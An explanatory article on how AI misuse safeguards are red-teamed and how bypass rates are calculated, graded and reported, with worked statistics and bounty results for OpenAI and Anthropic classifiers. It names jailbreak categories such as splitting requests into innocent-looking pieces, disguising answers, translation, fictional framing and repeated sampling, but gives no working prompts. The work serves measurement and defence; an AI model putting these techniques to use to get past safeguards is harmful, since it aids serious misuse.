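# Publishing how often AI safeguards are defeated in testing

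## How AI safeguards are tested and what can be published

Companies that offer large language models to the public try to stop those models from helping with serious misuse, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a bank's network. They test these safeguards with red teams, which are groups of people or programs that attack a system, with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses. Here, a red team looks for jailbreaks, also called bypasses, which are ways of prompting a model that defeat its safeguards. Some of the results become public, mainly through the system card, which is the report on testing and safety that a developer publishes with a model, and through reports by outside testers.

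No one in the industry promises that safeguards will always hold. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about its Claude Fable 5 model, that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible. It has also said that every safeguard in use is vulnerable to jailbreaks of limited scope, and that someone will probably find broader ones in time. Readers therefore learn little from being told only that testers defeated a safeguard. How often the testers succeeded, how much work it took and what kind of help they got from the model matter more, but attackers would want to know those things too.

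### The layers around a deployed model

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a deployed model from giving harmful help, and large developers use several together. One is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. A cleverly worded prompt can still get a harmful answer, so developers add misuse classifiers, which are separate automated systems that check requests, answers or the model's internal activity and block what looks harmful.

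OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6, a family of models from July 2026, show how different checks can work together. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), classifiers monitor the numerical activity inside the two more capable models, Sol and Terra, as they write. If the activity suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check reviews the content, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. A fast classifier also scans every conversation for biological, chemical or cyber topics. A slower reasoning model reviews whatever the fast classifier flags and blocks answers in a high-risk class.

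Anthropic's second generation of classifiers saves computation in the same way. A probe of the model's internal activity, which takes little computation, screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Because the probe doesn't block anything itself, Anthropic can tolerate many false alarms from it, and the whole system adds only about 1% to the computation required. Anthropic also had to choose the final threshold for blocking, and it set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. This "safety margin" denies honest users some legitimate help but lets fewer harmful requests through.

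Account monitoring works more slowly. OpenAI looks for patterns across many conversations, such as repeated attempts to chain software exploits together, and may restrict or ban the account. Access limits determine who can get the riskiest help. OpenAI reserves some cybersecurity and biology assistance for people and organisations it has vetted, and continues to monitor them.

### Why the score of one layer says little

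SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested several versions of one OpenAI model before its release in November 2026. One benchmark measured whether the model would help evade the screening that DNA synthesis companies apply to orders. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that an early version with the biology classifiers switched off refused 2.1% of the requests, while every version with production safeguards refused 100%. Readers who saw only the higher figure would miss a real weakness, though the lower figure alone would make the product look defenceless. SecureBio thought the weakness worth fixing because an attacker may get past the classifiers and a developer may switch them off for trusted customers. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request with the classifiers off.

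A good score for one layer needs the same care. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures describe the model alone, without classifiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that automated attackers wrote the prompts to beat earlier GPT models, which favours the newer model. So the 59% refusal rate does not mean that four in ten attackers got cyber help from GPT-5.6 Sol as customers used it.

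Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards gives the failure rate of the whole system only if the failures are unrelated. Suppose refusal training fails on 40 of 100 attack prompts and the classifiers miss 5 of the same 100. If the failures are unrelated, about 2 prompts get past both. But the number could be anywhere from 0, if the failures never coincide, to 5, if refusal training also fails on every prompt the classifiers miss. For biology, OpenAI trains its refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely, but only a test of the whole system can show whether this worked.

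In automated testing of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took the best jailbreak its search had found and measured what share of tasks an attacker could solve with it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The attacker could solve 83.0% with blocking switched off, 10.0% with the safeguards on, and 0% after further repairs. OpenAI used the same jailbreak throughout, and the 0% applies only to that jailbreak.

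### Automated attacks, bug bounties and expert red teams

In an automated attack, a program writes prompts, observes the results and tries again. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (counted in units of Nvidia's A100 chip) on such attacks against GPT-5.6. Automation makes it easy to repeat a test on each new model and count the attempts. But a fixed set of prompts becomes less informative once the developer has trained against similar prompts. OpenAI partly addressed this for GPT-6 Astra by taking half the prompts in its fixed tests from an attacker program it had not used in training.

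A bug bounty pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. It attracts people with unusual skills whom the company would never have thought to hire. Anthropic ran one against its first-generation classifiers, and participants found one jailbreak that worked across many questions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe the bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic run for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. To take part, a researcher needs the company's acceptance and must sign a secrecy agreement. The company then grades the researcher's findings by a rubric the researcher cannot see. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for their developers.

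Expert red teams come from specialist firms and from government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and they usually see more than a customer does. Four private organisations spent over a month testing GPT-5.6, and they could see the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. In earlier work on biological misuse, OpenAI gave UK AISI versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and switched off selected protections so that testers could probe one part at a time. This access makes attacks easier than they would be for a criminal, so a success may overstate what an ordinary attacker could do in the same time. For the same reason, a failed attack is better evidence of strong safeguards than it would be without that access.

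### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one specific behaviour. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks that yield something harmful from minor jailbreaks, which get a request through the safety margin but yield something that was probably harmless. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests without being redesigned for each one.

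Developers care most about universal jailbreaks because serious misuse takes many steps. OpenAI argues that a real cyber operation needs dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that needing a separate jailbreak for each one would hurt the model's performance and make the attacker's costs grow exponentially. In biology, OpenAI likewise expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help when things go wrong.

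Whether "exponentially" is the right word depends on what happens after a block. If an operation takes 50 steps and each attempt at a step has a 90% chance of getting through, an attacker who can retry blocked steps needs about 56 requests on average, too few to deter anyone. If every block means starting again from the beginning, perhaps because the company has closed the account, the average rises to about 1,900. The argument for worrying less about narrow jailbreaks therefore depends partly on account monitoring and on the labour of inventing a new trick for every step. It is weaker against a patient attacker with many accounts.

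A jailbreak can also make a model's answers worse, so the worst case for a developer is one that works broadly and leaves the model's ability intact. Some of the attacks on Anthropic's classifiers cut the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. The universal jailbreak that OpenAI's search found had almost no such effect. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

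Still, a single answer can matter if it supplies the one step an attacker was missing. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI prioritised broadly reusable attacks but also tracked task-specific failures that would enable an important step towards severe harm. There is also no agreed number of requests a jailbreak must work on to count as "universal" rather than "narrow". The testers OpenAI hired for GPT-5.6 first had to show prohibited output on "multiple examples", with longer tests to follow, while Anthropic refers to a wide range of harmful behaviours. So two companies that both report "no universal jailbreak" may have ruled out different things.

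### Six levels of detail

A developer that learns of a jailbreak can publish anything from a one-line admission to full instructions for reproducing it. In a hypothetical example, a company called Halden hires testers to attack its model's cybersecurity safeguards, and they succeed.

| Level of detail | What Halden would publish |
|---|---|
| 1. That a bypass exists | Testers found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. |
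| 2. How often attempts succeed | The jailbreak worked on 62 of 200 harmful test requests, or 31%. |
| 3. How much effort success took | Two testers needed 40 hours and 1,500 attempts to develop it, and they could see the classifiers' verdicts. |
| 4. The attack category | The jailbreak spreads one harmful request over several messages that look harmless separately. |
| 5. The technique | Instructions for dividing the request, disguising each part and ordering the messages. |
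| 6. The working prompts | The messages word for word, ready to paste. |

The 31% is a bypass rate, the share of test requests or attempts in which the safeguards failed. It means little until Halden says what it counted as a failure.

Real publications mix these levels. Anthropic's account of its second-generation classifiers reports one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours, and says no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It also names and briefly illustrates two attack categories: breaking harmful information into innocent-looking pieces, and having the model disguise its answer. Both had worked against the previous generation, so Anthropic was describing the old system's weaknesses as it announced the replacement. For the automated attack on GPT-5.6, OpenAI published the success rates and the computing effort but not the attack category. It describes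 its chapter on safeguards as the public summary of an internal report, which contains further details that could help attackers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret. They would let researchers describe their work "at a high level" once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. They also want regular public statistics on how many jailbreaks are found, how severe they are and how long they take to fix. Their proposal would allow researchers to publish bypass rates and attack categories, but it is less clear how much of a technique they could reveal.

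### The argument over publication

The main reason to publish test results is that developers evaluate their own safeguards. A company that reports a successful universal jailbreak harms its own reputation, so it has a motive to grade findings as minor. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, Anthropic's bounty terms forbid participants to disclose even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents. Customers and legislators then have only the company's word that its safeguards are strong, which makes disputes hard to settle. In June 2026 a US government order over a reported bypass led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline, and two weeks later the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wrote that the severity of the flaw "remains contested" (CNAS, 2026). Results can be published before the product is perfect. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October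 and published the embarrassing 2.1% on 2 December, after OpenAI had supplied the corrected version. An embargo, an agreed period of silence while the developer makes repairs, formalizes this sequence.

One argument against publishing is that some weaknesses remain unfixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves warn that an attacker could use a published jailbreak to collect dangerous information before the developer blocks it, and they cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. Publication can also make a flaw worse. In the draft severity scale that Anthropic proposed in 2026, a technique that is already public gets the maximum score for how easily attackers can obtain it, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

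Anthropic also cites the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. This comparison applies only partly to AI models. Thousands of organisations may run the same flawed program, and each needs to know what to patch. When a company hosts a model on its own computers, only that company can fix it, and customers who learn of a working jailbreak prompt can only use it. Other developers whose models share the weakness need the details, but they can receive them privately. Anthropic adds that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, so a published jailbreak technique would stay useful for longer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that fixes must be slow, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

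If a developer publishes only the figures and withholds the technique, outsiders cannot check the result. A reader who doubts Halden's 31% cannot repeat the test without the prompts, or judge whether 40 hours was a serious effort without knowing what the testers tried. Until the vulnerability is fixed, an attacker would want the same information.

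## How a bypass rate is calculated and what changes it

A bypass rate normally counts requests, not attempts. Testers start with a list of harmful requests and try each one up to K times, where K is the attempt budget. A grader, which may be a person, a rubric or a model, decides which answers count as successes. A request counts as bypassed if at least one of its attempts succeeds:

$$\text{bypass rate}=\frac{\text{requests with at least one success in up to } K \text{ attempts}}{\text{requests tested}}$$

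Halden's 31% therefore means that 62 of 200 requests got at least one harmful answer. It does not show whether the testers tried each request once or a hundred times. Research papers call this figure the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls that name misleading because it suggests that the figure is the share of attacks that succeeded.

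Dividing by attempts instead of by requests gives a much smaller number. Suppose testers make 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, and 150 of the 10,000 attempts succeed, all of them on the same 30 requests. The rate is 1.5% per attempt and 30% per request. The per-request rate matters more to an attacker who wants one particular answer. Anthropic's one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is a per-attempt figure, and readers can't convert it to a per-request rate without knowing how the testers spread their attempts over requests.

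The overall bypass rate also depends on how results are averaged. If 90 cyber requests have a bypass rate of 10% and 10 biology requests have a rate of 80%, the overall rate is 17% when each request counts equally and 45% when each category counts equally.

### How repeated attempts add up

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

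$$P(\text{at least one success})=1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 90 attempts all fail is 0.99^90, or about 40%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 60% of the time. With 400 attempts, the attacker succeeds 98% of the time against the same safeguard.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) tested the effect of repeating requests to Llama 2-7B, a small Meta model from 2023. On a single try, with no jailbreak, the model gave no successful answer to any of 50 harmful requests. The researchers then sent each request 100 times, word for word. A grader with a detailed rubric found at least one successful answer for half of the requests, and a rough manual check put the share at 42%.

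The formula holds for one request at a time, and requests differ in difficulty. If half of them have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half can never succeed, the average is still 1%. But after 90 attempts the bypass rate is about 42%, not 60%, and it can never pass 50%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to the spread of p across requests. From the rate R after n attempts per request, they can then predict the rate after a larger number N:

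$$R_N \approx 1-(1-R_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α comes from the fitted curve and is small when many requests are very hard, though not impossible, to bypass. If attacks have succeeded on 40% of requests after 100 attempts each and α is 0.4, the predicted rate at 1,000 attempts is 76%. Assuming the same p for every request would give 99%. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the rate at 1,000 to within 2 percentage points on average, while a simpler method was off by 12 points. Their prediction applies to an attacker who keeps using the same attack.

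Rankings can also change with the number of attempts allowed. In one of their tests on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the attack that did worse on a single attempt did better by the fifteenth. Comparing attacks that were allowed different numbers of attempts can therefore be close to meaningless. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a paper that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a competing one, and found that its own method was allowed 392 answers per request while the other was allowed one.

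*The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on randomness in jailbreak results, counts a request as bypassed only if every attempt succeeds, whereas the usual rule requires only one success. If each of five attempts has a 50% chance of success, the usual rule counts the request as bypassed 97% of the time and the strict rule 3%. The strict rule is useful for judging whether a jailbreak is dependable enough for a long operation, but it would badly understate the danger from an attacker who needs only one answer.

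### Who decides what counts as a success

The largest swing in bypass rate in any of the 2026 studies came from changing the grader. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models (models that anyone can download), using 50 requests, and compared three graders. The first, keyword matching, counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a bypass. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third is a language model, Qwen3-30B, that follows a published rubric called StrongREJECT, scoring refusals as zero and other answers by how specific and convincing they are.

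| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Repeated rewording | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Mean of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under the rubric. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one model, Vicuna-7B, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such an answer as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it gives no help. For the fictional scenario, the rubric found successes where the classifier found none, so the rubric isn't always stricter. The 2.7% figure may not be the true rate either, because nobody in this study checked the rubric grader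 against independent human labels. The models are also small and mostly old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial systems. But any test that equates "did not refuse" with "helped" can go wrong in the same way.

A grader's mistakes distort low rates most. Suppose a grader recognises a share T of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share F of the failures. If the true rate is r, the grader will on average report

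$$T\,r+F\,(1-r)$$

If the true rate is 1%, and the grader counts 90% of real successes (T) and 5% of failures (F) as successes, the reported rate is about 5.9%, and most of the reported successes are mistakes. Two reported rates may not be comparable even when the grader is equally accurate on both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. The reported rates are 60% and 46% because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

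*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) measured how large these errors are in practice. It tested six widely used graders on 400 answers from one set and 330 from another, all labelled by humans. JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with the human labels most often, on 92.3% of answers from the first set and 95.2% from the second. It wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of failed jailbreaks as successes. StrongREJECT's rubric came second on both sets. The team behind JADES also built the first set, which could favour their grader, but JADES also led on the second.

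A weaker grader, from the benchmark JailbreakBench, agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of the second set. Mu's figures imply that it counted about 85 answers as successful bypasses, 30 of which were failures, and missed 18 of the 73 real successes. Its bypass rate would have been 26%, against a true 22%. The two rates are close only because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel, so a grader that gets the overall rate about right may still be wrong about many individual answers.

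False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts, as successes do. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a grader with a 1% false alarm rate would, over 50 attempts per request, report a bypass for 39.5% of requests even if no answer were harmful. With JADES's 3.9% rate, the same calculation gives 86%. That rate was measured on a set without refusals, and plain refusals should be easier to grade. Still, a person needs to check the apparent successes before anyone can trust a very low bypass rate from a very large automated test.

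Grading errors can also hide successful attacks. Many graders are safety-trained language models, which sometimes refuse to grade. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, August 2026) found that its grader refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly answers to attacks that had worked. A second grader from another developer classified 167 of the 240 as successes. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the bypass rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards tested. Mu avoided this problem by using a model without refusal training for the graders that needed a language model.

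Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader was also inconsistent. Its verdict changed in 4.7% of cases when it graded the same text twice, so they used the majority of five verdicts. One of the two authors labelled 618 answers, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and counted 494 successes where the automated graders had counted 402. A single annotator who is also an author is not a neutral standard, but the result shows that automated grading can understate a bypass rate as well as inflate it.

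### Which attack settings the testers try

An automated attack usually has settings, such as which template to follow and how many times to revise a prompt. Papers tend to report results for one or a few of them. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (May 2026), Maple, Kumar and Tapwal tried many settings of two attacks on small open-weight models, using 100 requests. One attack has a second model revise the prompt. Its best setting bypassed the safeguards of Mistral-7B on 69% of requests, but at least one of its nine settings worked on 88%. The other attack puts the request into a code. Its best setting reached 81% on the same model, and its 36 settings together reached 100%. Across all five pairings of attack and model, the best single setting's rate was 18 to 33 percentage points below the combined rate for all settings.

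Reporting the best setting can also overstate the typical result. The code attack's 36 settings averaged 16% on Mistral-7B, while the best reached 81%. An attacker who picks a setting at random will do far worse than the published figure, though one who tries them all will do better.

Variety may not explain the whole gap of 18 to 33 points, though. Trying 36 settings also means making 36 attempts at each request, while the best setting alone gets only one. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to run the best setting 36 times on each request.

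Repeating a request many times can produce a high bypass rate even without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier study and sent each one to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with no jailbreak and the model's randomness turned up. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, although it used a different grader. Without a result for repetition alone, a reader can't tell how much of a high bypass rate is due to the jailbreak.

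Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the attack settings reversed which of two attacks did better. On Vicuna-7B, the rewording attack first beat the fictional scenario 64% to 32%. When they allowed the fictional scenario five answers per request instead of one, and cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, the fictional scenario led 66% to 16%.

### Which layer and which requests

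Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured how much the bypass rate depends on the safeguard. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, one at a time, using an attack program that searches through combinations of ready-made sentences. The attack succeeded on 74% of attempts with no safeguard, 3% with a misuse classifier, and between 65% and 75% with each of the other six safeguards.

In a second attack, a language model rewrote the request based on the target's reply. This attack got past the classifier on 19% of attempts, with about a thirtieth of the first attack's search effort. With no safeguard, it succeeded on only 22%. The classifier therefore made little difference to this attack, although it stopped nearly all attempts using the first one. A published bypass rate of 3% would have described only the first attack.

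Measuring each layer separately also made the combination look stronger than it was. Without the classifier, the individual results suggested that 47% of attempts would get past all six remaining safeguards. A direct attack on the six together succeeded in 57% of attempts.

A block rate, the share of attack prompts that a safeguard stops, can also mislead because it includes prompts that would have failed anyway. When the researchers repeated the tests on Llama 2, one safeguard blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed without it, so it had almost no effect on which prompts succeeded.

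Some tests include requests that were never harmful, so a model that answers them raises the bypass rate without helping anyone do harm. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests from the earlier study and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. The earlier study had reported a bypass rate above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for ten political requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues thought one of the ten clearly broke the rules, seven were borderline and two were fine.

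### What "no jailbreak found" means

Suppose Halden repairs its safeguards, hires testers for another 2,000 attempts, and none of them succeeds. The true chance of success per attempt could be zero, but it could also be small enough for 2,000 attempts to miss. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a run of 2,000 failures would still happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{2000}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/2000}\approx 0.15\%$$

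For large tests, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. Even if the test is sound, this is a weak guarantee. At a bypass rate of 0.15% per attempt, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within about 460 attempts, which a program can make quickly unless the company notices and closes the account.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble those a real attacker would make. Testers often try many versions of a few ideas. If Halden's 2,000 attempts were 20 ideas each worded 100 ways, and the wording hardly affected the results, the test would contain about 20 independent trials and the upper bound would be about 14%.

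The assumption fails more seriously when attackers learn. A good attacker studies each refusal and changes the next prompt, so p does not stay fixed. It may be practically zero for 2,000 attempts and then jump to 90% once the attacker discovers what works. The earlier failures therefore provide no upper bound on the later success rate, and the attacker can share the method with others.

Tailoring attacks to a model can make them succeed much more often, as in a case described by the US standards agency NIST. Its AI centre tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The upgraded model resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor had, but when testers developed new attacks specifically for it, their success rate was sharply higher.

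Learning from failed attempts doesn't always help, however. In early experiments for *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on misuse classifiers for Google's models, an attacker model that could see which of its previous attempts had failed did no better over ten turns than it did with ten independent first attempts. The researchers then used an automated search to improve the attacker's instructions, and its success rate on a single turn rose from 20% to 26%. An attacker model that gains nothing from its own failures doesn't represent a human expert well, so a test report should identify the attacker as well as the number of attempts.

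Alotaibi and Ahmed put all seven of their safeguards around Llama 2 and ran 300 automated searches for a jailbreak, none of which succeeded. They correctly reported that searches of that size had found no working attack, rather than claiming a bypass rate of zero. A safeguard that refuses everything will always have a bypass rate of zero, and this system also refused all 500 harmless requests they sent it, although Llama 2 already refused most of those by itself.

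### What a reader needs beside the rate

Official guidance is of limited help. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, left safeguard testing out of its July document on good evaluation practice. NIST's *New Report*, a notice about statistics for AI benchmarks, warns that common ways of reporting results can confuse different notions of performance or misstate the uncertainty. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* ask developers to first state what their safeguards must prevent and, preferably, who they must guard against.

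To let others reproduce a rate, Nguyen and colleagues would have researchers keep every prompt and answer in order. A developer can't publish that record without giving away the jailbreak. But readers can interpret a rate, though not check it, from facts that reveal much less about the technique:

- what kind of help the safeguards should prevent, and what kind of attacker they should stop
- the date, the exact version of the model, its randomness settings, and which safeguards were switched on
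- how many requests the testers used, how they chose them, which kinds of harm they cover, and whether answering them would really break the developer's rules
- whether the rate counts requests or attempts, and how it weights different categories
- the attempt budget for each request, the rule for stopping, and the total hours and computing, including any other models the attacker used
- what the testers could see or change, and whether they could learn from one attempt before making the next
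- how many attack settings they tried, with the best, average and combined rates
- the result of sending the unmodified requests with the same budget
- what counted as a success, who or what did the grading, how often the grader disagreed with people, and how the testers counted answers it refused to grade
- how much the rate varied when the testers repeated the whole test or, if they found nothing, the upper bound and the assumptions behind it
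- how many harmless requests the same system refused

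## What developers report from bug bounties and hired testers

Anthropic's published record of such tests goes back to early 2025, when it introduced misuse classifiers called Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which Anthropic used a language model to turn into training examples. One classifier checked each prompt, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it and could cut it off partway. By mid-February 2025, Anthropic had published results from three tests, each with a different setup.

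### Three tests in early 2025

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a private bug bounty on a prototype safeguard for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had tuned the prototype so strictly that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's public chat service. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively participated. The company gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions the jailbreak got the model to answer.

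An automated grader scored each answer for detail, and an answer passed if it earned at least half as many points as the answers of a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When an answer had to match the unguarded model's detail to pass, no report passed on more than five. Anthropic summarised this as finding no universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours. That figure is based on the low end of an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

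One reported attack did seem to work on every question. The cause was a software error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the answer classifier had flagged harmful content. Sharma and colleagues didn't count the attack, because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but an attacker who found the same error in a live product would still have gotten the answers.

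Other results probably overstate the testers' success. In the best reports, testers mostly exploited the grader, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by getting very long answers that scored points through sheer volume. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much partial success would help an attacker. The most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step of a long process, and partial information otherwise. If a ten-step process needs a detailed answer at every step, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But this treats the steps as independent and equally hard, which they acknowledge is a simplification. In the bounty, more than 30 reports passed on the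 easiest question and only four on the hardest, so an attacker who already knows how to do the hard steps has much better odds than 0.6%.

The second test was automated and used a later version of the classifiers. Anthropic had rebuilt them from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained them to block chemical-weapons content, and put them around the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This version was far more practical because it added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic. Jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the paper, gives the number of prompts as 10,000, but Sharma and colleagues report the result for 5,681 prompts, built with techniques they had kept out of the classifiers' training data. They also set the blocking thresholds to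 catch as many jailbreaks as possible in their own dataset. If that dataset included the test prompts, the 4.4% figure makes the classifiers look somewhat more effective than they are.

The 86% was bound to be high because Anthropic discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safeguards. When Sharma and colleagues ran a random sample of the human testers' prompts on a model with refusal training and no classifiers, only about 14% succeeded. Even a model with no safety training gave a passing answer to just 16%, probably because the testers had changed the questions so much to disguise them. The prototype's two classifiers together cut the rate on this sample to 0.5%. Both comparisons show that the classifiers helped a great deal, but neither 86% nor 14% is the chance that a typical attacker would have beaten Claude without them.

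The third test was a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic described the target only as a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the new classifiers, though the focus on chemical weapons suggests it was the later version rather than the prototype. Anthropic reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours. The number of people who passed the first question was also 339, so the participant count may leave out those who passed none.

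Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal. It judged another borderline because the participant had to give the model parts of the answer to the last question. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* adds that the other two participants used several separate jailbreaks. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, was Anthropic's partner in the challenge, so its matching totals are not an independent check.

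Anthropic pointed out two ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though on a live product it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them. The grader mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question, but Anthropic estimated that running the grader again would have changed the outcome for only 0.26% of all submissions.

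The private testers found no universal jailbreak and the public found one, but these numbers are too small to show that the private testers faced a stronger system. If testers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, a test of 4,720 hours will still find none about 28% of the time. The two groups also faced different questions, and the public got faster feedback.

In its January 2026 post about the next generation, Anthropic summarized the first generation's results without distinguishing between the three tests. It cited the fall from 86% to 4.4%, which came from the automated test, and a bounty "in which one universal jailbreak was found", which was the public challenge. It left out the private bounty, including the prototype that refused 44% of traffic.

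### One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bug bounties on four successive designs. Anthropic announced the last one in January 2026.

| Design | Model it guarded | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
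| One classifier that reads both together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| An internal probe, then probe and classifier combined | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The rate in the last row is one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, expressed per 1,000 attempts. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that design, and the one successful attack took 30 hours to develop.

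To count as a high-risk vulnerability, an attack had to get passing answers to more than five of eight target questions, so an attack that unlocked only five is not counted in the rate. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the answer from a model without safeguards. The nine reports from the 2025 bounty with passing answers to at least seven of ten questions would have met or nearly met this standard, although Anthropic could truthfully say that none was universal.

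The rate also divides the number of successful attack strategies, each of which has to work on at least six questions, by the number of single messages to the model. So 0.005 per thousand roughly measures how much work the testers did for each serious find, not the chance that a message gets a harmful answer, which could be far higher.

Cunningham and colleagues counted only messages from people whose requests the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude participants who were using the free access for something else. This seems fair, and if anything it raises the rate by reducing the number of attempts counted.

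However, finding only one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is weak evidence that the newest design is better. If it were no better than the oldest, testers would find 3.7 on average in that many attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as good as the third design, they would find one or none nearly half the time. Even these figures assume that attempts are independent, which they aren't when a tester spends 30 hours refining one idea.

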